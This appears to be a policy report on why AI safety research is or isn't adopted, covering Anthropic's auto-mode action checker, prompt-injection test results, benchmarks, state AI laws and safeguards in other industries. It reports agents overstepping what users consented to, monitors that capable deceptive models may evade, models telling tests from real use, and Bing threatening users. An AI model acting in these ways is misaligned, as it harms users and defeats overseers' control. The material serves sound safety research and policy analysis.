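Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has since measured how well people use these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That figure proves little by itself, because most of the actions are probably safe. So the company had 1,053 paid testers do a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

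An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would still have missed 110.

These numbers come from a company that wanted to make the automatic check its default and that benefits when its agents work longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people may be more careful with their own code. But human review would have to be several times better in real life to match the automatic check. Approval prompts can catch very little even when they are common in commercial products.

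Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which a separate AI model sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't argue for its actions to the checker, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the checker directly. This partly addresses the worry that one trick could fool both the agent and the checker. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass decides whether to block it.

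Vague requests are harder to deal with. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the change's history. Wang and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

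The check is very close to what Wang and colleagues call "intent anchoring", which they found in none of the 21 systems as of April 2026. Anthropic was already testing the check in March and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. It's unclear how much the company drew on the academic papers. But the lack of commercial use in April was evidently a poor reason to think the idea didn't work.

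It may be harder to persuade companies to use trust labels. Wang and colleagues considered whether the effort of deciding how far to trust each source puts companies off, but companies had not adopted the low-effort versions either. Their remaining guess, which they haven't tested, is that people find it natural to judge whether an action is risky but not whether a piece of data is trustworthy. The published results also vary. One labelling system blocked every attack in its own evaluation, while another guaranteed security on only 77% of the tasks tested. Wang and colleagues' study relied on public documents, so some companies may use labels without saying so.

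### Benchmarks that their makers don't use

Researchers also produce tests, which companies can ignore just as easily. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a method for scoring a model's answers. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

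The developers hoped that companies would use safety benchmarks to track progress and compare models, and that outsiders would use them to hold companies to account. But they didn't use published benchmarks when they evaluated deployed systems themselves. Those working in industry described constantly changing internal tests that drew on red-teaming, logs of what users had typed, and user complaints. One developer suspected that companies published safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

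Only one of the five researchers regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to keep improving his but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. This can become a vicious circle, because a benchmark that nobody maintains gets less useful and companies then have even less reason to adopt it.

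Benchmarks need maintenance partly because publishing them makes them less reliable. Companies train models on text from the internet, so a model may have been trained on the questions before it is tested. One developer estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. Benchmarks also need updating because the harms change. He mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs, which an older set of questions would not cover.

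Agreeing on the right answers can also be difficult. A developer working on a mental health benchmark found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, so his team held training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Another developer thought such disagreement was worth recording, because people in different countries object to different stereotypes. A company deciding whether to release a model may get little help from either kind of benchmark if it doesn't know what score is good enough.

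The study covered only five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common these problems are. None of the five focused on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, and companies may treat those tests differently. Still, developers have little reason to belittle their own benchmarks, so their admission that they don't use published ones deserves some weight. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect information on which benchmarks companies use and share it with the developers.

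### What researchers choose to study

Research can also be of little use to companies because it deals with the wrong problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts.

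These percentages exaggerate the neglect because they are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which aren't about safety. By the study's figures, roughly 115 of the papers on high-risk topics counted as safety research, or about one in six of the 693 safety papers, after dividing the credit for joint papers between institutions. The count also relied on keywords, so it would miss a paper on hospital chatbots that used none of the chosen words.

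Some narrower gaps are more worrying. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies already use both widely. They found none on users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. They also had AI models sort the papers on testing, and the models classified only about 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with what happens after release.

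Companies are ahead of the published research on filters. Little has been published on how well filters work on real traffic or how many customers they drive away. Outside researchers can't easily study this because companies hold the records of what users ask and how models respond. Companies could publish more, but evidence that a product harms people can invite lawsuits. They may also be doing this research privately, which a count of papers would miss.

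Companies' interests may influence what they publish. In an older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one (39%) were about improving training from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 19 (24%) were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing by examining its internal numbers. Only nine (11%) were about testing for dangerous abilities.

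None of the 80 papers focused on safety when AI systems interact with each other, or on controlling a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Delaney and colleagues compared how much each kind of research could help companies improve their reputation, comply with regulation and make better products. They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas: interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and experiments that create a misbehaving model to study it.

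The 2024 count found no company papers on controlling untrusted models, but within about two years one of the three companies, Anthropic, had put a related measure into a product. Anthropic designed its automatic check to block harmful actions whatever their cause, including a model pursuing goals of its own. The count is now mainly of historical interest. Companies can change what they work on quickly, and some of that work may never become a paper.

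### Is the hard part inventing methods or getting them used?

Some people who write about AI safety think that companies would quickly adopt a good, cheap alignment method, so the hard part is inventing one. They argue that AI company leaders have private doubts about the safety of what they are building and would welcome a working method from anyone. Others think that usable measures are already available but unused, and that existing methods could have prevented some of the incidents so far.

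*what if we solve ai safety but no one cares*, a discussion on LessWrong, contains versions of both views. The opening post describes a scenario in which researchers solve AI safety next year and companies ignore the solution. The companies might think that dangerous AI is still far off, misunderstand the method, fear losing money to competitors, or be too keen on their own ideas to care.

Some replies are more hopeful. One commenter expects that a solution that performed well would spread, because many everyday faults in AI products are mild versions of the same problem, in which a system pursues a measurable target instead of what people want. Another thinks adoption would depend mostly on cost. If the method were cheap, companies would use it, even if only to tick a box marked "safety", but they might leave out the inconvenient parts until it barely resembled the original. If it were expensive,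 they would probably avoid it, unless large companies lobbied to make it compulsory in order to burden smaller rivals.

The fast spread of training from human feedback supports the optimists, but OpenAI's text watermark is evidence against them. The watermark was cheap to run, yet OpenAI left it unused for years, partly because customers might have disliked it. A safety method therefore has to be cheap, effective and acceptable to customers, and the optimists tend to assume that customers will accept it.

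The two camps are also partly talking about different problems. Nobody has yet shown how to align AI systems much more capable than people, so companies can't be blamed for not adopting a way to do it. It is harder to tell whether companies are ignoring good safeguards for the systems they already sell.

The dispute over whether the research is ready depends on how many of the unused methods work at an acceptable cost. Suppose researchers have published 200 methods and companies use eight. If only ten of the 200, including those eight, work at an acceptable cost, companies could usefully adopt two more. If 60 do, they could adopt 52 more. The number of unused methods is the same in both cases, so counting them doesn't show whether the research is ready.

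Independent teams could test whether the research is ready by picking published methods at random, running them on current commercial systems and recording what each one costs. If most failed, or if companies were already using nearly all of those that passed, the main obstacle would be a lack of usable methods. Those who say usable measures are sitting idle would be right if many methods passed and companies that could reasonably have known about them still weren't using them a year or two later.

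RTBAS, a system that asks for the user's approval only when an action looks risky, is a good candidate for such a test. According to Wang and colleagues, it stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and made the agent only 2% less useful, yet none of the 21 systems had adopted it. If outsiders repeated that result on a current agent, it would be strong evidence that a good measure had gone unused. But even this case is not clear-cut, because Codex already does something similar by asking for approval mainly when an action would go outside a restricted area.

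### From older models to frontier ones

Outside researchers often have to work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes these models as only several months behind the most capable private ones and easier to study. That gap is fairly small, but it grows while a paper is being written and reviewed.

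Some methods clearly carry over from one kind of system to another. Training from human feedback, for example, worked on simulated robots and later on chatbots. But nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often a safeguard that works on an older open model also works on a frontier one.

The same attacks can succeed at very different rates on different models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. With the agents' permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against newer Claude models but 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher who had tested only one of these models would have got a very misleading picture of the others. The results favor Anthropic, which paid for the test,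 and the test left out protections that both companies build into their own browser tools.

Results from older models probably carry over to newer ones least reliably for safeguards against deception. A monitor that catches a model too weak to hide what it is doing may miss a more capable one. If such a safeguard works on an older model, a frontier developer has good reason to run its own test, but not yet to rely on the safeguard.

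A filter that is ready for ChatGPT may be of no use for a model that people run on their own computers. A company can put a filter between its private model and the public, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that anyone running a downloaded model can easily switch such a filter off. Safeguards for open models therefore have to survive deliberate tampering.

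## Why are governments slow to act on research?

Governments can require safeguards that companies won't adopt on their own, but they are often slow to use research too. Only one of the outside findings about AI models that the Belfer Center counted is known to have led to binding government action. Studies of city governments suggest that adoption often depends more on whether officials already have a routine the new measure fits into than on the reasons researchers tend to assume, which are that officials haven't seen the evidence or don't find it convincing. With AI, governments also face the harder question of how much evidence they need before acting.

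### How research reaches officials

The sociologist Carol Weiss spent much of her career studying what officials do with research. In a 1979 article, she argued that a study settles a decision directly only in an unlikely set of circumstances. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of the article, lists eight. Officials must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The decision must depend at least partly on information, and they must know what information they need. A study must then provide it in terms that fit their choices, with clear and well-supported findings that arrive in time. Officials must also understand the findings, and the findings can't go against strong political interests.

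If each of these eight conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all of them would hold only about 6% of the time. In practice some of them probably occur together, which raises that figure. But a good study can still fail to influence a decision for many reasons unrelated to its quality.

Weiss thought research more often influences policy slowly, by changing how people think about a problem, and called this "enlightenment". An official picks up an idea from colleagues or the press and later treats it as common sense, without knowing which study it came from. Conaway, who has spent a career connecting research with policy, thinks this indirect use is probably far more common than direct use. In AI, the idea that developers should test models for dangerous abilities has probably influenced more officials than any single test result.

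Wrong ideas can spread in the same way. Weiss warned that newsworthy studies can crowd out important ones, and that supporters of almost any policy can find some research in its favour. Officials also use research to defend positions they already hold or to deflect criticism.

Weiss later studied DARE, a programme that officials kept for years despite good evidence that it didn't work. A police officer visited American primary schools for an hour a week to teach children to refuse drugs. At one time 60% to 80% of school districts ran it. Randomised evaluations found that children who took the course were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. In a seminar recorded in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, Weiss said her team had interviewed decision-makers in 16 districts. Some had never expected an hour a week to change what teenagers did five years later. They valued DARE because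 children got to know a police officer, and because the police met children who weren't in trouble. Many districts eventually cut back or dropped the programme, about eight years after the first evaluation.

An official who seems to ignore a study may want something the researchers did not measure. Other officials may accept the finding but have no chance to act on it. John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains why such chances are rare. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes Kingdon's theory as dividing policymaking into three streams: problems, policies and politics. A major change requires that, at the same time, people are paying attention to a problem, experts have a workable proposal, and politicians have a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Most windows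 close before anyone uses them, so supporters need to have a proposal ready.

The Chatsworth rail crash opened such a window for automatic braking, which investigators had long recommended. But legislators in a hurry can pass a measure that costs more than it saves, as Congress may have done after the crash. Kingdon's theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because nobody can predict when the next window will open.

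### What people say gets in the way

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of why governments do or don't use evidence. The studies came from more than 59 countries and were mostly about health. The table shows how many studies found each factor to be an obstacle or a help.

| Factor | Obstacle | Help |
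|---|---|---|
| Access to research and how well researchers share it | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of the findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Collaboration between researchers and policymakers | 8 | 49 |
| Relationships with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

These counts show what people mention, which may differ from what matters most. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported perceptions and only 11 reported direct observations. Academics wrote 137 of the studies, while policymakers helped write three. When participants included researchers, they often outnumbered the officials. The answers were surprisingly similar in rich and poor countries and in fields as different as health and criminal justice. Oliver and colleagues suspect this may be because the studies used similar methods.

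Poor access is also a flattering explanation for researchers, because it implies that officials would act if they could read the work. We can test this by looking at whether officials who already have the results act on them.

### What 30 American cities did with their own results

The Behavioural Insights Team's North American office helps governments write letters and emails that encourage people to do things such as pay a bill on time. Between 2015 and 2019, it ran randomised trials with American cities under unusually favourable conditions. City staff helped design each message and cleared legal and political obstacles beforehand. After each trial, the staff received a short, non-technical report and a presentation. The messages were cheap, and on average they raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

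In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 of these trials, which 67 departments in 30 cities had run. Starting in March 2021, they asked every department whether it had used any of the tested messages since its trial. Departments had done so after only 20 of the trials (27%). DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) break down the results in a policy brief with the same title.

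| | Trials | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| **Result of the trial** | | |
| No effect, or a negative one | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Positive, but not statistically significant | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Positive and statistically significant | 33 | 10 (30%) |
| **Type of message** | | |
| Changed a message the city already sent | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| New message | 52 | 6 (12%) |

Overall, cities were only slightly more likely to adopt a message if the trial had shown that it worked, but they were much more likely to adopt it if they had been sending something similar before the trial. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar teams, to predict the results. On average, these people expected cities to adopt changes to existing messages 11 percentage points more often than new messages. The actual gap was 55 points.

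DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. If a city already mails a yearly tax notice, someone has the job of sending it, and improving the wording takes little effort. But if a trial introduces a new message, nobody has the job of sending it after the trial ends. Whenever a city did not adopt a new message, it had gone back to sending nothing.

Evidence affected adoption when cities were changing messages they already sent. They adopted 90% of the changes with a significant benefit (9 of 10) and 45% of those without one (5 of 11). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 23 new messages with a significant benefit, of which the cities kept one.

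These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the departments at random to test old or new messages, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the gap was about as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, as for letters, so postage doesn't explain it. The gap also held between departments of the same city, so differences in how well cities were run probably don't explain it either. Staff turnover may have contributed. Cities adopted 33% of the messages when someone who had worked on the trial was still on staff, and 19% when nobody was, though this difference could be chance.

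The researchers also surveyed officials, including staff who had worked on 25 of the trials that found a benefit but led to no adoption. The officials said that priority from decision-makers would help most, and that stronger evidence and reminders would help least. One explained that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, so it was dropped unless a manager expected it. If the cities had adopted every message that worked, their results would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The messages they did adopt improved results by about 0.9 points.

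### What Brazilian mayors did with other people's results

The American staff knew what their trials had found, and most who mentioned the results years later remembered them correctly. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when politicians learn about research from elsewhere. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in Brazil, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. Earlier trials had shown that such letters work. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder increased tax compliance by 10%, and one that also said most people pay on time increased it by 20%.

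About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. Among municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

To get that figure, the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, because mayors who choose to attend a talk on research may be unusually keen on new policies. They then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who didn't attend. An invitation alone therefore raised adoption by about 4 points (0.38 × 10). The estimate for attending is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

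Other results make a real effect more likely. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors and had less reason to exaggerate. Mayors who had attended, and their tax staff, later estimated more accurately how well reminders work. In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, could give up lottery tickets to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and about three-quarters revised their own estimates after seeing a result.

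Hjort and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the mayors responded to the evidence or merely to hearing about reminder letters. A plain recommendation from a trusted organisation might have worked just as well. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they found signs that cities were easier to persuade at the session if they were already sending letters. That would match their American results, but another model fitted the data about as well.

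Together, the two studies suggest that telling officials about research helps when they don't already know about it and can act on it cheaply. Once they know about it, more evidence adds little unless someone has the job of using it.

### How far this applies to AI

Passing an AI law is much harder than sending a tax reminder. A mayor can order the letter at little cost, and nobody is likely to lobby against it. An American state law usually needs a majority in two chambers and a governor's signature, and an AI law may impose costs on some of the world's richest companies. A city can also test a letter on thousands of residents and count the payments within months, but nobody can run a randomised trial to see whether a law prevents a catastrophe. Governments will therefore probably adopt costly AI rules at a lower rate than the 27% found in American cities. Weiss likewise thought that the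 decisions studies affect directly are usually minor.

AI has an advantage over unpaid water bills because politicians can win attention by acting on it. A determined legislator can push a proposal past the inertia that stopped most of the new letters. The finding about routines probably applies to AI too, because a government should find it easier to require what companies already do than to make them start something new.

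### The evidence dilemma

The cities could wait for the results of a trial, but governments may have to decide on AI rules before comparable evidence exists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing may not resolve the dilemma, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

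People who want stronger evidence first have good arguments. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools. If a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions with a search engine, restricting chatbots achieves little. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further and opposed new kinds of regulation until researchers understood the marginal risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases to check them against.

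Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no data on a new kind of disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

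Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This example shows that people can misuse such a demand, but not that everyone who makes it is wrong. There was already strong evidence against smoking in 1965, whereas nobody had seen an AI system cause mass casualties when Casper and colleagues wrote. They criticise five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing their links to companies. Readers should have known about those links, but the links don't make the co-authors' argument wrong.

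A strong argument for passing some rules while evidence is weak distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with an AI system, for example by banning a use. A process rule governs how the developer does its work, for example by requiring it to assess risks and report accidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, because the assessments and reports produce the missing evidence.

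Suppose a safeguard would cost companies $100 million a year and would prevent $400 million of harm a year if a suspected danger is real. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected benefit is $80 million a year, which is less than the cost, so the government shouldn't require the safeguard yet. Now suppose a reporting rule costs $5 million and would reveal within a year whether the danger is real. There is a 20% chance that the government will then require the safeguard, for a net gain of $300 million a year. The reporting rule's expected benefit is therefore $60 million a year, well above its cost.

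The calculation assumes that officials act on the reports. The American cities often didn't act on trials they had run themselves, so a government that requires reports also needs staff to read and respond to them. Companies can also treat reporting as a formality. Casper and colleagues describe the downside of registering large models as practically negligible, but some of the 15 measures they recommend have larger downsides. The 15 include independent risk assessments and monitoring after release. By their count, the EU had at least partly adopted 14 of them by February 2025, while the United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

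The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, that policy should speed up the production of evidence, partly through more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when a government should do more than gather information.

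### California says no, then yes

American states have now had that argument over proposals for published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Similar ideas had appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, reporting to government, and outside scrutiny of developers' risk assessments.

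State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents within 72 hours, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. In August legislators softened the bill by dropping criminal penalties for false statements and a proposed state agency for frontier models, and by limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

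Opponents were not satisfied. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with such risks. Developers of open models feared being held liable for what others did with models they no longer controlled. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Casper and colleagues accept that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, but argue that there may be no better ones until governments can evaluate models well. They add that a reporting rule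 that covers the wrong company only creates some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is a good defence of the bill's reporting duties, but a weaker one of its ban on risky releases.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had co-written the 2024 article with Bommasani. In its final report in June 2025, the group recommended more disclosure, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and outside assessment. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

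SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not ban risky releases or require audits, although a draft from July 2025 would have required audits from 2030. It also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold as SB 1047, even though Newsom had earlier objected to judging models by size.

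No AI system caused mass casualties between the veto and the signing, so proof of that kind of harm can't explain why Newsom signed the second bill after vetoing the first. The new bill required much less, and nearly all of its remaining requirements were process regulation. Many of the companies it covered were already publishing frameworks, so the law made an existing practice compulsory, much as the cities kept improvements to letters they already sent. Newsom also had advice he had commissioned himself. A simpler explanation is that companies had less reason to fight a bill that would cost them less. One case can't show which of these factors mattered most.

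### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became weaker in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The state has already opened registration for these developers, as The Paypers (2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*.

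Industry groups and the Trump administration objected that each state would end up with different rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies have a fair complaint if they must report the same incident to several states in different forms and by different deadlines. But the laws overlap heavily, so a company that prepares a good framework for one has done much of the work of complying with the others.

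Illinois went ahead anyway and, in July 2026, enacted SB 315, which includes the audit requirement that California had dropped. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as of December, is the only one in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, but the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, two years after those in SB 1047 would have started.

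## What makes organisations adopt safeguards?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large AI companies to adopt certain safety practices. These laws are so new that there is little evidence on whether they make companies behave more safely. Other industries have spent decades trying to get organisations to use safeguards, with mixed success. A rule or a promise can quickly lead organisations to adopt a safeguard formally, but people's behaviour depends much more on training, follow-up and whether anyone checks.

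### A duty to answer

The NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, can only make recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the law requires the Secretary to answer in writing within 90 days. The answer must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything it will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the answer. NTSB staff then grade the answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and they keep the file open until the department acts or the board stops pursuing the recommendation.

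The NTSB reports that recipients have accepted just over 80% of its recommendations, while AI companies publicly acted on only 14% of the serious outside findings that Casper and colleagues counted. The two figures measure different things. The NTSB asks for a specific change and follows it up for years, while many AI evaluators only report what a model did. The NTSB's figure also includes changes that took a long time, as automatic train braking did.

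The duty to answer doesn't fully explain the 80% either, because the figure includes recommendations to railways, manufacturers and other private bodies, which have no such legal duty. The NTSB's investigators are also respected, and they usually make their recommendations after an accident that has already embarrassed the recipient.

A better argument for the duty is that it makes refusals visible. A regulator that thinks a safeguard costs too much can reject it, but must give reasons that outsiders can check. For AI, such a duty would show which findings companies had acted on without saying so, which they had rejected and which nobody had read. It would also take little work. The 179 serious findings appeared over 42 months, so the companies together would have had to answer about 50 a year. Some answers would need to stay confidential until the company had fixed the flaw. Companies could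 also send empty replies, a risk the NTSB addresses by grading the replies it receives.

### What inspectors in other industries can do

In a Belfer Center study, Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. In practice, an evaluator would have a right to see the model, the company would have to respond to the findings and fix serious faults, and someone would verify the fixes and check later whether they had lasted.

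American bodies already have powers of this kind:

| Field | Body | A power that most AI evaluators lack |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Inspecting factories and ordering recalls |
| Drugs | FDA | Keeping a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective |
| Energy | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Stationing inspectors at nuclear plants and ordering a reactor to shut down |
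| Transport | NTSB | Demanding evidence after an accident and getting a written answer from the government |
| Finance | Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Reading a bank's confidential records and setting deadlines for repairs |

The comparison shows which powers AI evaluators lack, but not how much safer AI would be if they had them. Some of these powers also have serious drawbacks. Drug approval takes years, and patients who would have benefited from a good drug have to wait for it.

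Approval before sale also depends on tests that people trust. Researchers can count how many patients recover in a drug trial, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will deceive its users. Governments could require companies to respond to safety findings now, without first settling which tests are good enough to decide whether a model can be released.

### Showing people their own performance

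Hospitals often try a gentler method called audit and feedback. Someone measures how often professionals follow a recommended practice, such as prescribing the right antibiotic, and shows them the result, usually beside their colleagues' results or a target. People tend to overestimate how well they do, so seeing the figures may be enough to make them change.

Noah Ivers and colleagues published the latest review of this method in 2025 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research. It covers 292 randomised trials. On average, feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed recommended practice by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was 2.7 points, and a quarter of results showed no improvement or a decline. If staff clean their hands on 40% of the occasions when they should, feedback with the average effect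 would raise that to about 46%.

Feedback worked better when performance was poor to begin with. It also worked better when it went to individuals instead of teams, compared them with the best performers instead of the average, came with a plan for improving, and involved a local colleague they knew. These findings come from comparing trials that differed in many other ways, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

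The closest equivalent in AI is a public scorecard such as the Future of Life Institute's. But a scorecard lacks several features that seemed to help in hospitals, because it goes to a whole company, comes from an outsider and contains no plan for improving.

AI companies could copy the hospital method more closely. A company could tell each product team how often it had finished its safety tests before setting a launch date, show it the best team's figure and have a colleague help it catch up. That would be cheap, and a gain of a few percentage points would be worthwhile. But the method wouldn't help much where managers already know their teams skip tests and have decided the launch matters more.

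### A checklist that worked until it was compulsory

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They check, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether anyone has left a sponge inside the patient.

Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States, and published the results in 2009. They compared 3,733 surgical patients treated before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

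Those gains are very large for a one-page checklist, and the study's design leaves room for doubt about their cause. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the same months could have contributed. Staff also knew that researchers were watching. They carried out all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked for only 57% of patients after the change, up from 34% before, and it would be surprising if that increase alone had nearly halved the death rate.

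Ontario then had almost all its hospitals use the checklist, and from July 2010 required them to report publicly how often they did so. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) asked the hospitals when they had started using it and compared the three months before with the three months after, across 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Complications barely changed. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with anything close to the halving in the earlier study.

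In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation for its result was that many teams hadn't really used the checklist. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick 19 boxes without anyone in the room stopping to listen. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered and had help from the researchers, while Ontario didn't require team training. Three months may also have been too short for surgeons to change their habits. A simpler explanation, according to sceptics, is that the first study greatly exaggerated the benefit.

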